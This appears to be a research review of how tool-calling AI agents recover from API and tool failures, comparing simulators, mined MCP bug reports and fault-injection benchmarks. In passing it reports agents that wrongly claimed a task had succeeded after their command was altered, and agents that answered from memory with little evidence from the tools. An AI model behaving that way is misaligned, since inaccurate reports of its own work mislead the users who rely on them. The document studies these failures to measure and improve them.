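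Zhang and colleagues tested Fission-GRPO on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a public benchmark of tool use that allows up to 20 retries after an error. They define the recovery rate as the share of runs that eventually succeed after at least one error, which is stricter than PALADIN's definition. By this measure, the untrained Qwen3-8B recovers about 20% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 recovers more than half the time. Fission-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points on average and its overall accuracy from 42.75% under ordinary GRPO to 46.75%. Success without any error rose by only 1.75 points, so most of the gain came from recovery. The gain was not simply the result of more training, because Fission-GRPO still led by 5.0 points in one setting and 2.4 in another when the number of updates was held equal.

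These gains are much smaller than PALADIN's, but they are more credible evidence of a learned skill because the model has no catalogue to consult and different people designed the training and the benchmark.

The evidence that fresh errors matter is weaker. Accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues ran the corrective updates less often, but this also reduced the total number of updates. They did not compare their method with one that used the same number of corrections from errors collected in advance.

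Fission-GRPO also introduces an artefact, because it trains the agent on error messages for misunderstandings that a live tool would not flag. Suppose the user asks for flights on Friday and the model searches for Saturday. The request is valid, so a real airline's server would return Saturday's flights. The simulator instead makes up an error, because the call differs from the correct one.

The simulator's error messages can also reveal more than a real API's would. Zhang and colleagues cite a message saying that a parameter called `status` "expects value OPEN" as an example of not revealing the answer. A real API might list the permitted values, but it couldn't identify the one the user wanted. Two human raters judged 96% of 100 messages free of such leaks. Claude Sonnet 4, whose messages the simulator was trained to imitate, rated how well the messages located the fault and how useful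 they were. Nobody measured how closely they resembled a real server's errors.

The simulator covers only mistakes by the agent, such as made-up parameters or steps in the wrong order. It omits outages and rate limits, which are not the agent's fault.

### How well language models imitate a failing API

Researchers turned to simulated tools because live ones kept changing or disappearing. ToolBench relied on live services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, so the same agent could get different scores in different months. StableToolBench, a successor from 2024, added a store of recorded responses and a language model to answer calls that the store didn't cover. CRITICTOOL (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to their own tool-calling errors, uses a recorded response if there is one, then tries the live service, and has GPT-4o simulate a response if neither is available.

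Little work had measured how realistic such stand-ins are before *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared them with real responses. The paper also introduced MirrorAPI, a simulator made by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on about 95,000 requests and responses, most of them real. The table gives results for APIs that were not in MirrorAPI's training data. The rating, from 1 to 10, is GPT-4o's judgement of how well a response fits the documentation and the request. Overlap is a BLEU score from 0 to 100, which measures word sequences shared with the real response.

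| Simulator | Rating, successful calls | Rating, failed calls | Overlap, successful calls | Overlap, failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.93 | 2.06 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| o1-preview, prompted | 7.67 | 1.81 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| MirrorAPI, trained | 6.86 | 8.28 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

The prompted models imitated failures much worse than successes, and the stronger reasoning model was no better at it. Training on real responses solved most of the problem, probably because error messages are formulaic and a model can learn them from enough examples.

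But Guo and colleagues had first removed many of the failures that matter for recovery. They kept about 10,000 calls that failed because of missing or incorrect parameters, but discarded those that failed because of temporary outages, along with responses that contradicted the documentation. They acknowledge that connection problems are common in practice and that their project does not address them. When they compared agents in real and simulated environments, they also dropped every request that involved a broken tool. Agents then did about as well with MirrorAPI as with the real services, which shows that MirrorAPI imitates working tools well.

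A simulator can also be wrong about whether a call fails. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) took 50 real calls to Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service, half of which had succeeded and half failed. A simulator built only from the documentation agreed with the real service on 58% of them, where chance would give 50%. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often by inventing restrictions, and accepted 8 of the 25 that Lark had refused. Its error messages were generic templates without Lark's codes and structure. Wang and colleagues then sent Lark valid calls and deliberately broken versions of them, and had a language model write a second simulator that reproduced the recorded responses. Agreement rose to 94%. The sample is small and comes from one service, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

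PALADIN's simulator is closer to the first kind, because GPT-5 had no record of how each service fails. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4o, so the scores above may understate GPT-5's performance, but no model can infer a service's undocumented error codes.

Recovery also depends on what happens after the agent responds. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models of early 2026 a tool's code, the current contents of its database and a call, and asked for the tool's message and the resulting changes to the database. On 20 failed calls, six of the models reproduced the exact error message 80% to 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 15% of the time, because it left off the formatting around the message. So models can imitate errors well when they can see the code. They did badly on calls that succeeded and changed the database. When three to six entries should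 have changed, the models got the new state entirely right in only 8.5% to 17.5% of cases.

The test is strict, since some entries are timestamps that no model could predict, and the models ran without extended reasoning. But the mistakes were hard to detect from the message. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong states in cases with three or more changes came with a perfectly correct message. In a simulated booking, the agent might retry after an error and read that the seat is reserved, then find no reservation on its next call. It would then be practising recovery from a fault the simulator created by accident.

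Replaying recorded API responses reduces the amount of invented data but can produce false errors. In *Firefly* (2026), a system for generating tool-use data, 78.9% of the responses that reach the agent are exact copies of real API output. If the agent makes a call unlike any on record, the simulator returns an error instead of making up a response, so a valid but unusual request looks like a mistake. An agent trained on this data could learn to avoid the alternatives it might need when the usual call fails.

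Other simulators cover a narrower range of failures. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model simulates every tool. The prompt gives four sample errors, all of them the caller's fault, such as a missing recipient for an email. *SynthTools* (2025) uses a language model to invent error messages with matching HTTP codes, and checks them by hand and with another language model. These checks can show that an error is plausible, but not that any real service would return it.

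### Does practice have to be lifelike?

A good reply to these objections is that training doesn't need to look like the real thing to work. Pilots, for example, learn in flight simulators. An agent that has seen a rate limit worded in many ways may learn to respond to the meaning rather than the wording. Domain randomisation relies on the same idea. It varies simulated conditions so much that real ones are likely to fall somewhere among them.

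The best support comes from Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on office tasks, once in a benchmark's own software and once with the model o4-mini imitating that software. Training in the imitation gave higher success rates than training in the original, at 64.7% versus 60.8% on tasks that involved two applications and 34.5% versus 28.6% on tasks that involved three. Li and colleagues attribute this to better error messages. When the agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, the original software returned a short, fixed failure message, while o4-mini returned a message explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break.

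Models may therefore learn more from unrealistic errors than from real ones, at least early on. The Fission-GRPO experiments also support this, because practice at recovering helped even when the error message was uninformative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulator's messages with one generic sentence for every error, the 8-billion-parameter model still gained 1.25 points over ordinary GRPO, compared with 4.0 points with the specific messages.

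Both results have limits. In the office experiment, o4-mini also determined which attempts earned a reward, so the two kinds of practice may have differed in more than their messages. The "real" environment was a benchmark program, not a live service. Li and colleagues warn that their simulator may introduce biases that make it differ from real deployments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that factual errors and contradictions in synthetic environments can teach agents spurious policies.

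Unrealistic wording in the error messages is probably a minor problem for PALADIN. "Rate limit exceeded" means the same whether it arrives in two neat fields or in a page of HTML, and a capable language model has read plenty of both before this training. Unrealistic fault frequencies or environment replies would matter more, because the right action depends on them. Variety in the transcripts helps only if it extends to these features. About 40,000 of PALADIN's transcripts contain a failure, or roughly 730 for each catalogue entry if they are evenly spread, which leaves room for many different tasks and phrasings. But if updating the proxy settings restores the connection in all 730, the agent gets no practice at noticing when that fix fails.

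## How do failures in live tools differ from the catalogue?

PALADIN's test weighted every class of error equally, but developers' records of live tools show a much more uneven mix. Most of the recorded failures last until someone fixes the software. Some begin in the layers between the agent and the tool, which a catalogue of API errors doesn't cover. The records are also heavily biased, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

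### What developers report

The largest collection comes from GitHub, a site where developers publish code and discuss its problems. In September 2025, Iannillo and colleagues gathered 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers from two online directories and downloaded up to 200 recent threads from each repository. A thread is a bug report, a request or a proposed code change, with its comments. They removed duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages, which left 57,240 threads. GPT-4o then classified each thread by failure mode and by how persistent the failure was. It found no failure in 42,411 threads and classed 10,393 of the other 14,829 as explicit errors.

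For 13,824 of these failures, GPT-4o settled on both a mode and a persistence:

| What the tool does | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an error message | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Returns a wrong value in a valid format | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Never answers | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Returns the wrong type or structure | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
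| Answers late | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Returns a slightly wrong value | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| **All** | **12,616 (91.3%)** | **1,104 (8.0%)** | **104 (0.75%)** | **100%** |

The first column of figures is the surprising one. About seven in ten reported failures come with an error message, so a catalogue that concentrates on error messages covers most of the ground. But only one failure in 133 is transient. Earlier, an invented world in which 10% of 429 errors were transient was enough to make a second retry a poor bet. Among the explicit errors here, the share is 1%. (A 429 is probably transient more often than the average error in a bug report, so the 1% shouldn't replace the 10% for that error in particular.)

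Two researchers also labelled 117 threads by hand. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These figures appear to compare the two researchers with each other, so they show that the categories are clear enough for people to apply, but are weaker evidence that GPT-4o applied them correctly.

### What is usually broken

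*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines 407 closed bug reports about the protocol from 279 repositories that use its Python kit. It assigns 419 labels to these reports, since a report can describe several faults. About 32% of the labels concern how a server defines and runs its tools, 29% concern its connection to the host (the application in which the agent runs), and 27% concern the server's setup.

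Many of these faults occur before the agent has done anything. In 49 cases the server lacked a software package or had an incompatible version. In ten, the host couldn't find the program it was supposed to launch. In the flight search example, `search_flights` might be missing from the agent's list of tools, or every call to it might fail because of a package the agent can't install. Other faults appear only after a call succeeds. Seven reports describe responses so large or badly split that they could exceed the model's context limit or stall the exchange.

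Only five labels concern network configuration, and one concerns an outage or other infrastructure problem, although such failures make up much of a typical error catalogue. They are rare here largely because Taraghi and colleagues looked only for faults in the server's own code. An airline's rate limit, for example, would not qualify even if many agents ran into it.

In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) sorted 833 threads by hand into 11 categories and 27 subcategories. Faults in declaring tools, running them or passing on their results account for 23.0%, mismatched data formats for 17.6%, and mishandled settings or stored state for 17.2%. The study is only a partial check on the larger dataset, because the two projects share four researchers and draw their repositories from the same pool of 1,774.

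In some of the threads, servers reported success while doing the wrong thing. One server returned empty results for any address with underscores, although the matching notes existed. Another returned the source code of a notebook cell with one character on each line.

Both teams also surveyed developers, and the answers show that the number of bug reports is a poor measure of how common a fault is. Two thirds of the developers who answered Taraghi and colleagues had encountered faults in how software handles a tool's response, more than for any other fault. Yet only 18 of the 419 labels (4%) belong to that group. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 67% of 55 developers had encountered a closely related fault, in which a result goes missing or arrives garbled.

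According to the abstract, developers in the second survey had met an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories, but the average in the results table is 44%, or about 12. The survey used an earlier list of 45 items, and 44% of 45 is about 20, so the abstract probably combines the right count with the wrong total.

### Valid commands that change on the way

A call can also go wrong between the agent and the tool, even when the tool works perfectly. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 47,828 shell commands (text instructions to an operating system) that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex ran on Windows. They come from 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. Unlike the GitHub threads, these are records of actual calls, including the ones nobody complained about.

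A command may pass through several programs before it takes effect, and each may reinterpret it. For example, `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which prints the value of a variable called `test`. To find such changes, Yang and colleagues replayed the recorded commands through the same programs but replaced the last one with a probe that only logged what it received. They then used the replaced program's parser to check whether the meaning had changed, because two different strings can mean the same thing.

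About a quarter of the commands, 11,982, contained code, special characters or long text that the route might alter. The route changed 1,199 of these (10.0%), or 2.5% of all commands. The most common change merged pairs of backslashes into single ones. Of 663 commands that ran with this change, 535 carried out the wrong action without a reported error.

The errors that did appear were usually misleading. A parse error normally means that the agent wrote an invalid command, but in 306 of the sessions' 426 parse errors, the agent's text was valid and the route had damaged it. The agents recovered from 162 of these by retrying, which took two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retries and didn't retry the other 114.

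The usual remedy for a malformed request is to correct it, but here the request was already correct. In a separate test, 13 models each tried three times to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks, using a route that strips them. All the models wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent wrongly reporting success.

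Better recovery training may not fix live failures in which the delivery route changes the agent's command. Yang and colleagues built a program that delivers commands without reinterpreting them. In their benchmark, repairing the route rescued 137 of the 173 failed tasks that had a changed command, even though the agents' recorded actions stayed the same. Showing two models exactly how their commands had changed made no significant difference to their scores.

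The 10% shouldn't be taken as a general rate. On Linux, every command that went to the shell as a single argument arrived unchanged, including 161,214 from developers outside the company. In the Windows sessions those developers contributed, only 7 of 657 vulnerable commands changed. But the problem occurs across products. All ten agent programs the team tested altered some calls in at least one configuration, as did 10 of 22 MCP servers.

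### Failures by type of tool

The mix also depends on which tools an agent uses. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, ran 11 models on 40 tasks in real desktop software, including a calendar, email, a browser and a command line. They sorted the failed calls by cause within each group of tools:

| Type of tool | Share of all calls | Main causes of failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Command line and sessions | 79.8% | Faulty command or script 53.3%, missing file or resource 27.3% |
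| Reading and writing files | 13.4% | Missing file or resource 59.5%, error while the tool ran 33.3% |
| Application data and messages | 6.7% | Error while the tool ran 100% |

The agent probably caused most of the failures in the first two groups by writing a bad command or assuming that a file existed. Repeating the same call would not help, but looking for the right file might. The application tools show the opposite pattern, although the 100% may be based on few failures because these tools receive so few calls.

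Liang and colleagues used real applications but required that tasks not depend on live APIs or changing outside data, so that every model had the same starting point. Rate limits and outages at outside services were therefore unlikely to occur.

In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with real software, every model triggered errors while running tools, but how often they did so had no significant correlation with their overall success. One suggested explanation is that models learn how a tool works from its error messages. Most models still did worse in runs that contained errors than in runs without them.

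### How the mix changes a recovery rate

An agent that can only repeat a failed call once would recover from 100% of failures in a simulator where every fault clears after one call. Under the mined mix, the same agent would recover from between 0.75% and 8.74% of failures.

The calculation is a weighted average. Let $f_k$ be the share of failures in the field that are of kind $k$, and let $r_k$ be the agent's recovery rate on that kind. Then

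$$R_{\text{field}} = \sum_k f_k\, r_k.$$

The retrying agent always recovers from transient failures and never from permanent ones. Its success on intermittent failures, $r_{\text{int}}$, depends on whether the second call happens to fall in a good spell. So

$$R_{\text{field}} = 0.0075 \times 1 + 0.0799 \times r_{\text{int}} + 0.9126 \times 0.$$

If $r_{\text{int}}$ is 0, the result is 0.75%, and if it is 1, the result is 8.74%.

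The mix of failure types can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose a second agent recovers from only 70% of transient failures, but also from 60% of intermittent and 50% of permanent ones, because it sometimes finds another tool. In a simulator with only transient faults, it recovers from 70% of failures and the retrying agent recovers from 100%. Under the mined mix, the second agent recovers from about 51% and the retrying agent from less than 9%.

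The same formula can forecast field results from simulator results if two conditions hold. First, $r_k$ must be the same in the field as in the simulator, which is in doubt if the simulated messages or replies are unrealistic. Second, the kinds must be narrow enough that failures of the same kind have similar chances of recovery. For example, a suspended account and a renamed field are both permanent failures, but an agent may be able to work around the renamed field by reading the tool's documentation.

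Some failures in live tools will be of kinds that nobody tested. Recovery from these could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so if they make up a share $u$ of all failures, the forecast for overall recovery is a range of width $u$. For example, suppose an agent recovers from 90% of explicit errors and hasn't been tested on any other kind of failure. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the mined mix, so the agent's overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 64% to 93%. More tests on explicit errors wouldn't narrow this range much.

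### How far the mined mix is from real failure rates

Iannillo and colleagues call their distribution a stress profile because GitHub threads over-represent problems that persist and that others can reproduce. A developer who gets a 429 rate-limit error, waits a minute and succeeds has little reason to write a bug report. When someone reports a short-lived failure, the maintainers may not be able to reproduce it. Taraghi and colleagues removed 309 of 3,591 bug reports because developers had closed them as stale, duplicate or not reproducible. This filter makes sense in a study of confirmed defects, but it probably removes short-lived failures more often than lasting ones.

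Iannillo and colleagues support the mined mix by pointing to an older study, in which 61.4% of 520 software faults from 18 space missions were consistently reproducible. The comparison gives limited reassurance because those too were software faults, and an agent's tools also depend on networks, accounts and other people's servers.

Counting threads also creates a bias in the other direction, because a thread usually records a defect once, however many calls it causes to fail. If a supplier renames a field and nobody notices for a week, thousands of calls may fail and produce a single report. Counting failed calls instead would give that defect more weight.

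Records of actual operations would settle much of this. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, publishes some information about its tool errors, which it sorts into invalid arguments, an unexpected environment (such as a missing file), outages at outside providers, timeouts and cancellations by the user. Cursor reports that after a push to improve reliability in 2026, at least 99% of calls to every tool worked, and often 99.9%. If failures are independent, an agent that makes 50 calls would meet at least one failure in 39% of tasks at the lower figure and in 5% at the higher one. Cursor's error categories describe causes and not persistence, so they can't replace the mined weights.

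Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has broader data on a related problem, failed requests to AI models rather than to their tools. Its *State of AI Engineering* covers companies that run AI systems in production. According to KBI.Media's *Companies Rushing to Scale AI Are Running Into Operational Limits*, an account of the 2026 edition, about 5% of requests to models fail, and capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. Requests to models pass through the same sort of web service as requests to tools.

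Capacity limits often clear with time. If all of them cleared by the next attempt, and nothing else did, the agent that only retries would recover from about 60% of these failures. For transient failures to make up 60% of the mined mix as well, each would have to be about 200 times less likely than the other kinds to end up in a GitHub thread:

$$\frac{104 \times 200}{104 \times 200 + 13{,}720} \approx 0.60.$$

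That correction is very large but plausible, since there may be even fewer than one report for every few hundred brief overloads. The true share of tool failures that are transient could therefore be 1% or well over half, and it surely varies between services. The mined mix is still useful for testing an agent against lasting failures, which a simulator with easy retries would miss, but it is a poor basis for estimating an average recovery rate.

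### What happened when agents faced the mined mix

For an experiment, Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and can interfere with each call. It can replace the result with an error, replace about a third of the result's words, change a value's type, delay the answer by 30 seconds or withhold it. It chooses a failure mode and a persistence at random, weighted by the mined frequencies.

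The team used 25 tasks, each involving one server with several tools. They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, the programs that run the agent loop. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through, and three times with faults. That makes 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. GPT-4o-mini scored each completed run five times, and the team kept the median. Runs that didn't finish scored zero.

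The average task completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the fault injector inactive to 3.23 with faults. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished without crashing or running out of time, depending on the model and framework. The score dropped by 57% even among runs that finished both with and without faults, so the main problem was poor answers.

A score of 3.23 is a weaker measure of recovery than it may seem, because most of the agents had little chance to recover. The injector picks a fault at the first call, and if the fault is permanent, it affects every later call to every tool. An agent that gets a permanent error message therefore has no working tool to switch to, whereas a bug in one real tool would often leave others usable. The scoring adds to the problem, since one run received zero on every measure even though the agent correctly told the user that the map search was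 unavailable and offered to try another approach.

The experiment also contained almost no short-lived failures. Of 1,905 injected faults, three were transient and six intermittent. These counts are low partly because a permanent fault repeats on every call and partly because, as the team acknowledges, the injector triggers intermittent faults much less often than the mined figures imply. So even this experiment can't show how agents handle failures that call for a retry.

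The agents seemed to misread the faults. In the reasoning the team examined, all from the larger model in one framework, the model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters or format, and it never worked out whether a failure was permanent. Across all runs, though, agents followed 57% of failures with a call to a different tool and only 21% with another call to the same one. Switching is a reasonable response to a lasting failure, but it couldn't help much when the injector had broken everything.

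The larger model tolerated faults no better than the smaller one, with both keeping about the same fraction of their fault-free scores. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest advantage for either. The 120B model finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, against 95.6% for the 20B model, but about half of that gap also appeared in runs without faults. When the 120B model did finish, its answers scored slightly higher, at 3.68 against 3.26. Both models come from one family, are far behind the best models of late 2026, and ran with a short context window. If no tool works, a more capable model also has few ways to show better recovery.

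The choice of framework may matter more, though the evidence is weak. Agents in LangChain, a popular open-source framework, lost the least performance when faults occurred. Faults reduced performance by 0.93 points more in a plan-and-execute loop than in LangChain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.86. The extra loss for OpenAI's Agents SDK was 0.84 points, with an interval that includes zero. Iannillo and colleagues did not correct for testing several differences at once, and they describe the effect as suggestive.

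The plan-and-execute loop also called tools far more often than the other two frameworks and met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain and 1.8 in OpenAI's kit. After a failure it moved to another tool 68% of the time, while agents in the other two frameworks stopped calling tools and wrote an answer in nearly half of cases. Some of LangChain's lead may come from answers that the model remembered. In 14 of its 150 runs with faults, the judge found a plausible answer with little or no evidence from the tools, compared with 4 for the plan-and-execute loop. In one such run, the model converted every unit from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion. Answering from memory works for conversion factors because they don't change, but it would give outdated travel fares.

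## Does practice on some faults help with faults of another kind?

No error catalogue can list every way a live tool may fail, so a trained agent will eventually meet a kind of fault it has never practised on. Two research groups studied this in 2026 by training models on some kinds of problems and testing them on others. In their results, practice helped with a new kind of fault when the agent had already practised the right response, such as making the correct call. It helped much less when the new fault called for a different response, such as stopping. Both groups trained small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and nearly all their tests used simulated tools.

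### An idea from robotics

A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over on a real floor, because simulated friction never quite matches real friction. Engineers address this with domain randomisation, which means varying the friction, weights, lighting and sensor noise throughout training so that the real values probably fall within the range. One project trained a drone to fly without any real images.

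The method looks for the policy with the best average performance over all these conditions:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one setting of the simulator, $p$ is the distribution the engineers draw settings from, and $J$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi_\theta$ in that setting. Settings that $p$ never produces don't affect training. A robot that has practised on many levels of friction should cope with a new level in the same range, but the method doesn't prepare it for a broken motor.

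Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply domain randomisation to agents that call tools. They vary spelling mistakes and confusing tool names in training, much as one would vary friction and lighting for a robot. They deliberately left out runtime errors such as timeouts, so a timeout is a kind of fault the agent did not practise on.

### Twenty-two ways to disturb a tool call

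Their benchmark starts from 199 short tasks from five existing tests of tool use. They altered these tasks in 22 ways, which gave 3,522 altered versions, and measured how much accuracy 21 models lost. The examples here adapt the alterations to the flight search:

| What changes | Example | Types | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or documentation | The user asks for "flihgts" to Oslo | 4 | Under 5 points |
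| List of available tools | A second tool is also called `search_flights` but takes the wrong arguments | 6 | 10 to 20 points |
| Clues for choosing between tools | `search_flights_Budget` sounds cheap, but its description gives a higher cost | 6 | About 40 points |
| Result of the first call | The tool returns a 429 | 6 | About 30 points |

Each alteration has some basis in a GitHub bug report or a published study. Zhou and colleagues rechecked every report and replaced two that described something else. They found no report that exactly matched four of the alterations.

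Larger models were not reliably better at handling runtime errors. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.3. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model tested, lost 27.6. All 21 models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

### A model that never practised on runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Fission-GRPO builds on. They used about 3,900 examples, each with an altered request, tool list or description. They rewarded the model for choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments correctly. They then compared it with a public model that other researchers had trained in the same way on unaltered examples.

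The researchers expected training on altered examples to help with similar alterations but not with runtime errors. To their surprise, the model trained on altered examples lost 23.1 points under runtime errors, compared with 31.5 for the model trained on ordinary examples. They describe this as closing about 27% of the gap, and an earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, highlights the same figure.

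The size of this gain depends on the comparison. The untrained model lost only 23.7 points, almost the same as the model trained on altered examples. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, including one that learned from ordinary examples by supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

| What the first call returns | Untrained | SFT, ordinary examples | RL, ordinary examples | RL, altered examples |
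|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 60.8% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Timeout | 54.3% | 3.5% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit (429) | 19.1% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Invalid credentials (401) | 19.6% | 1.0% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error (500) | 39.7% | 2.0% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 2.5% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Response in an unexpected structure | 35.7% | 2.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
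| **Average over the six errors** | **37.1%** | **2.1%** | **32.3%** | **41.2%** |

Ordinary RL training made the model slightly better when tools worked but 4.8 points worse when they failed. Training on altered examples avoided that loss and raised the score 4.1 points above the untrained model's, which explains the 8.9-point gap between the two RL models. A rough calculation that treats all the test runs as independent gives the 4.1-point improvement a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true improvement could be close to zero. Zhou and colleagues report a significance test against the model trained on ordinary examples, but not against the untrained one.

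The harm probably comes from this training recipe, not from RL in general. The same recipe also lowered two other small models' accuracy after errors, from 36.8% to 32.5% and from 34.3% to 33.2%. But two RL-trained models based on Qwen3-8B scored 44.9% and 41.8%, compared with 38.0% for Qwen3-8B.

Training on more varied examples didn't bring more benefit either. A version trained on half ordinary and half altered examples scored 42.6% after runtime errors, about the same as the version trained only on altered ones.

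### Fewer agents gave up

The biggest change was in how often the model gave up. Across the six errors, each RL model had 1,194 chances to recover. The model trained on ordinary examples failed 808 times, and in 380 of these failures it didn't make another call. In one case, it had the user's token and was checking a bank balance when the tool timed out. Instead of trying again, it asked the user for the token a second time.

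The model trained on altered examples failed 702 times and gave up in about 240 of those cases. Its wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the new attempts were mistaken, but give-ups fell by about four times as much. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training produced a more persistent retry policy. The counts fit that conclusion but don't show why practice with confusing tool names should make a model more persistent. Varied examples may make the model rely less on the exact form of its training conversations, so that it is less likely to give up after an unexpected message.

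This benchmark always rewards persistence. After the error, the model gets one more turn and scores only if it makes the correct call, even when the error is a 401 message that the credentials are invalid or expired. In PALADIN's error catalogue, the right response to an invalid key is to stop and report it, but an agent that did so here would score zero. The model also can't wait for a rate limit to reset. Some low scores may therefore reflect good judgement. For example, o4-mini made the correct call 62.3% of the time after a timeout but only 9.5% of the time after a 401.

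When a timeout can recur up to three times, the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary examples falls from 47.7% to 14.6%. A model that made the right call 47.7% of the time after each of three errors would get through all three about 11% of the time ($0.477^3$), so repeated chances to fail would produce most of this fall. Zhou and colleagues don't report the same test for the model trained on altered examples, which would have been the most direct check on its persistence. Persistence would also help much less with the mix of failures from GitHub, because most of them are permanent.

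A second experiment gives cleaner evidence of transfer. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on altered wording and altered tool lists, then tested it on misleading clues about which tool to use. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary RL training and 16.2% without training. The gain over ordinary RL was 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). It can't just come from avoiding harm done by ordinary RL, because the untrained model did worst. Another model, which also practised on misleading clues, reached 30.3% with the same number of examples. Measured against ordinary RL, practice on the other kinds of trouble gave a little over a third of the gain from practice that included misleading clues.

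However, the two kinds of fault in that experiment are fairly similar. Duplicate tool names and misleading clues both require the model to choose between easily confused tools, so reading the descriptions carefully helps with both.

### Why agents trained on clean examples ignored errors

The model trained by SFT on ordinary examples has the lowest scores in the table. It did about as well as the untrained model when tools worked, but made the right call only 2.1% of the time after an error. Zhou and colleagues don't break down these failures, but Lv and colleagues studied a similar problem in more detail.

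They built a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, such as their coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices. They replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory. A task might give a phone number and ask for the location, which requires one tool to find the name and another to find the coordinates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 such tasks, once by SFT and once by RL, and tested it on 880 others about different places.

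In the tests, they broke one tool at a time and provided a substitute where the task called for one. The tool returned an error, returned nothing, named another tool to use, or gave a corrected value for one of its arguments. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over the three tools they broke:

| What the broken tool returns | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
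| "This tool is unavailable now" | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Nothing | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| The name of a tool to use instead | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| A corrected value | 29.5% | 57.6% | 83.8% |

These figures cover all 880 tasks, including many that don't need the broken tool, so the losses on affected tasks must be larger.

The SFT model scored between 55% and 58% whatever the broken tool returned, even a message naming the right tool. The RL model lost only about 2 points when the message named the right tool, but it lost 29 when the tool returned nothing, slightly more than the SFT model's 27. RL therefore helped most when the message included instructions.

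One of the printed transcripts shows how the SFT model went wrong. A distance tool returned a message that it now required `mode=3`. The RL model repeated the call with that value, but the SFT model interpreted the new mode to mean that one of the two places was now the "main point" and looked up an irrelevant phone number.

Lv and colleagues suggest that SFT leads to this behaviour because every tool works in the example transcripts, so checking whether a search succeeded never helps the model predict the next recorded action. The model still has to copy values such as coordinates from the results, but nothing in the transcripts teaches it that a result might be an error, so it learns to follow its plan as if each step had worked.

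In RL, a model that ignores an error usually gets the answer wrong and loses reward, so training encourages it to read what the tools return. The comparison with SFT isn't entirely fair, because the sandbox returned basic error codes when a call failed during RL training, so the RL model practised on some errors while the SFT model saw none. That practice doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since RL did much less damage than SFT in the 3-billion-parameter models even without deliberate practice on runtime errors.

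### Did more training make things worse?

Both models became more accurate after tool errors as training went on. Between early training and the end, the RL model's accuracy after an error rose from 41.5% to 67.7%, and the SFT model's rose from 43.0% to 55.3%. Lv and colleagues report that both models became less able to adapt, which is true only of how much accuracy they lost when a tool returned an error. That loss grew from 12.5 to 23.6 points for the RL model and from 22.6 to 27.0 for the SFT model, but a model that solves more tasks can also lose more accuracy when a tool fails.

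A separate score for adapting to the failure gives better support to their claim. It starts at 1 and falls with each repeat of the failed call:

$$\text{AES} = e^{-(n_{\text{old}}-1)}$$

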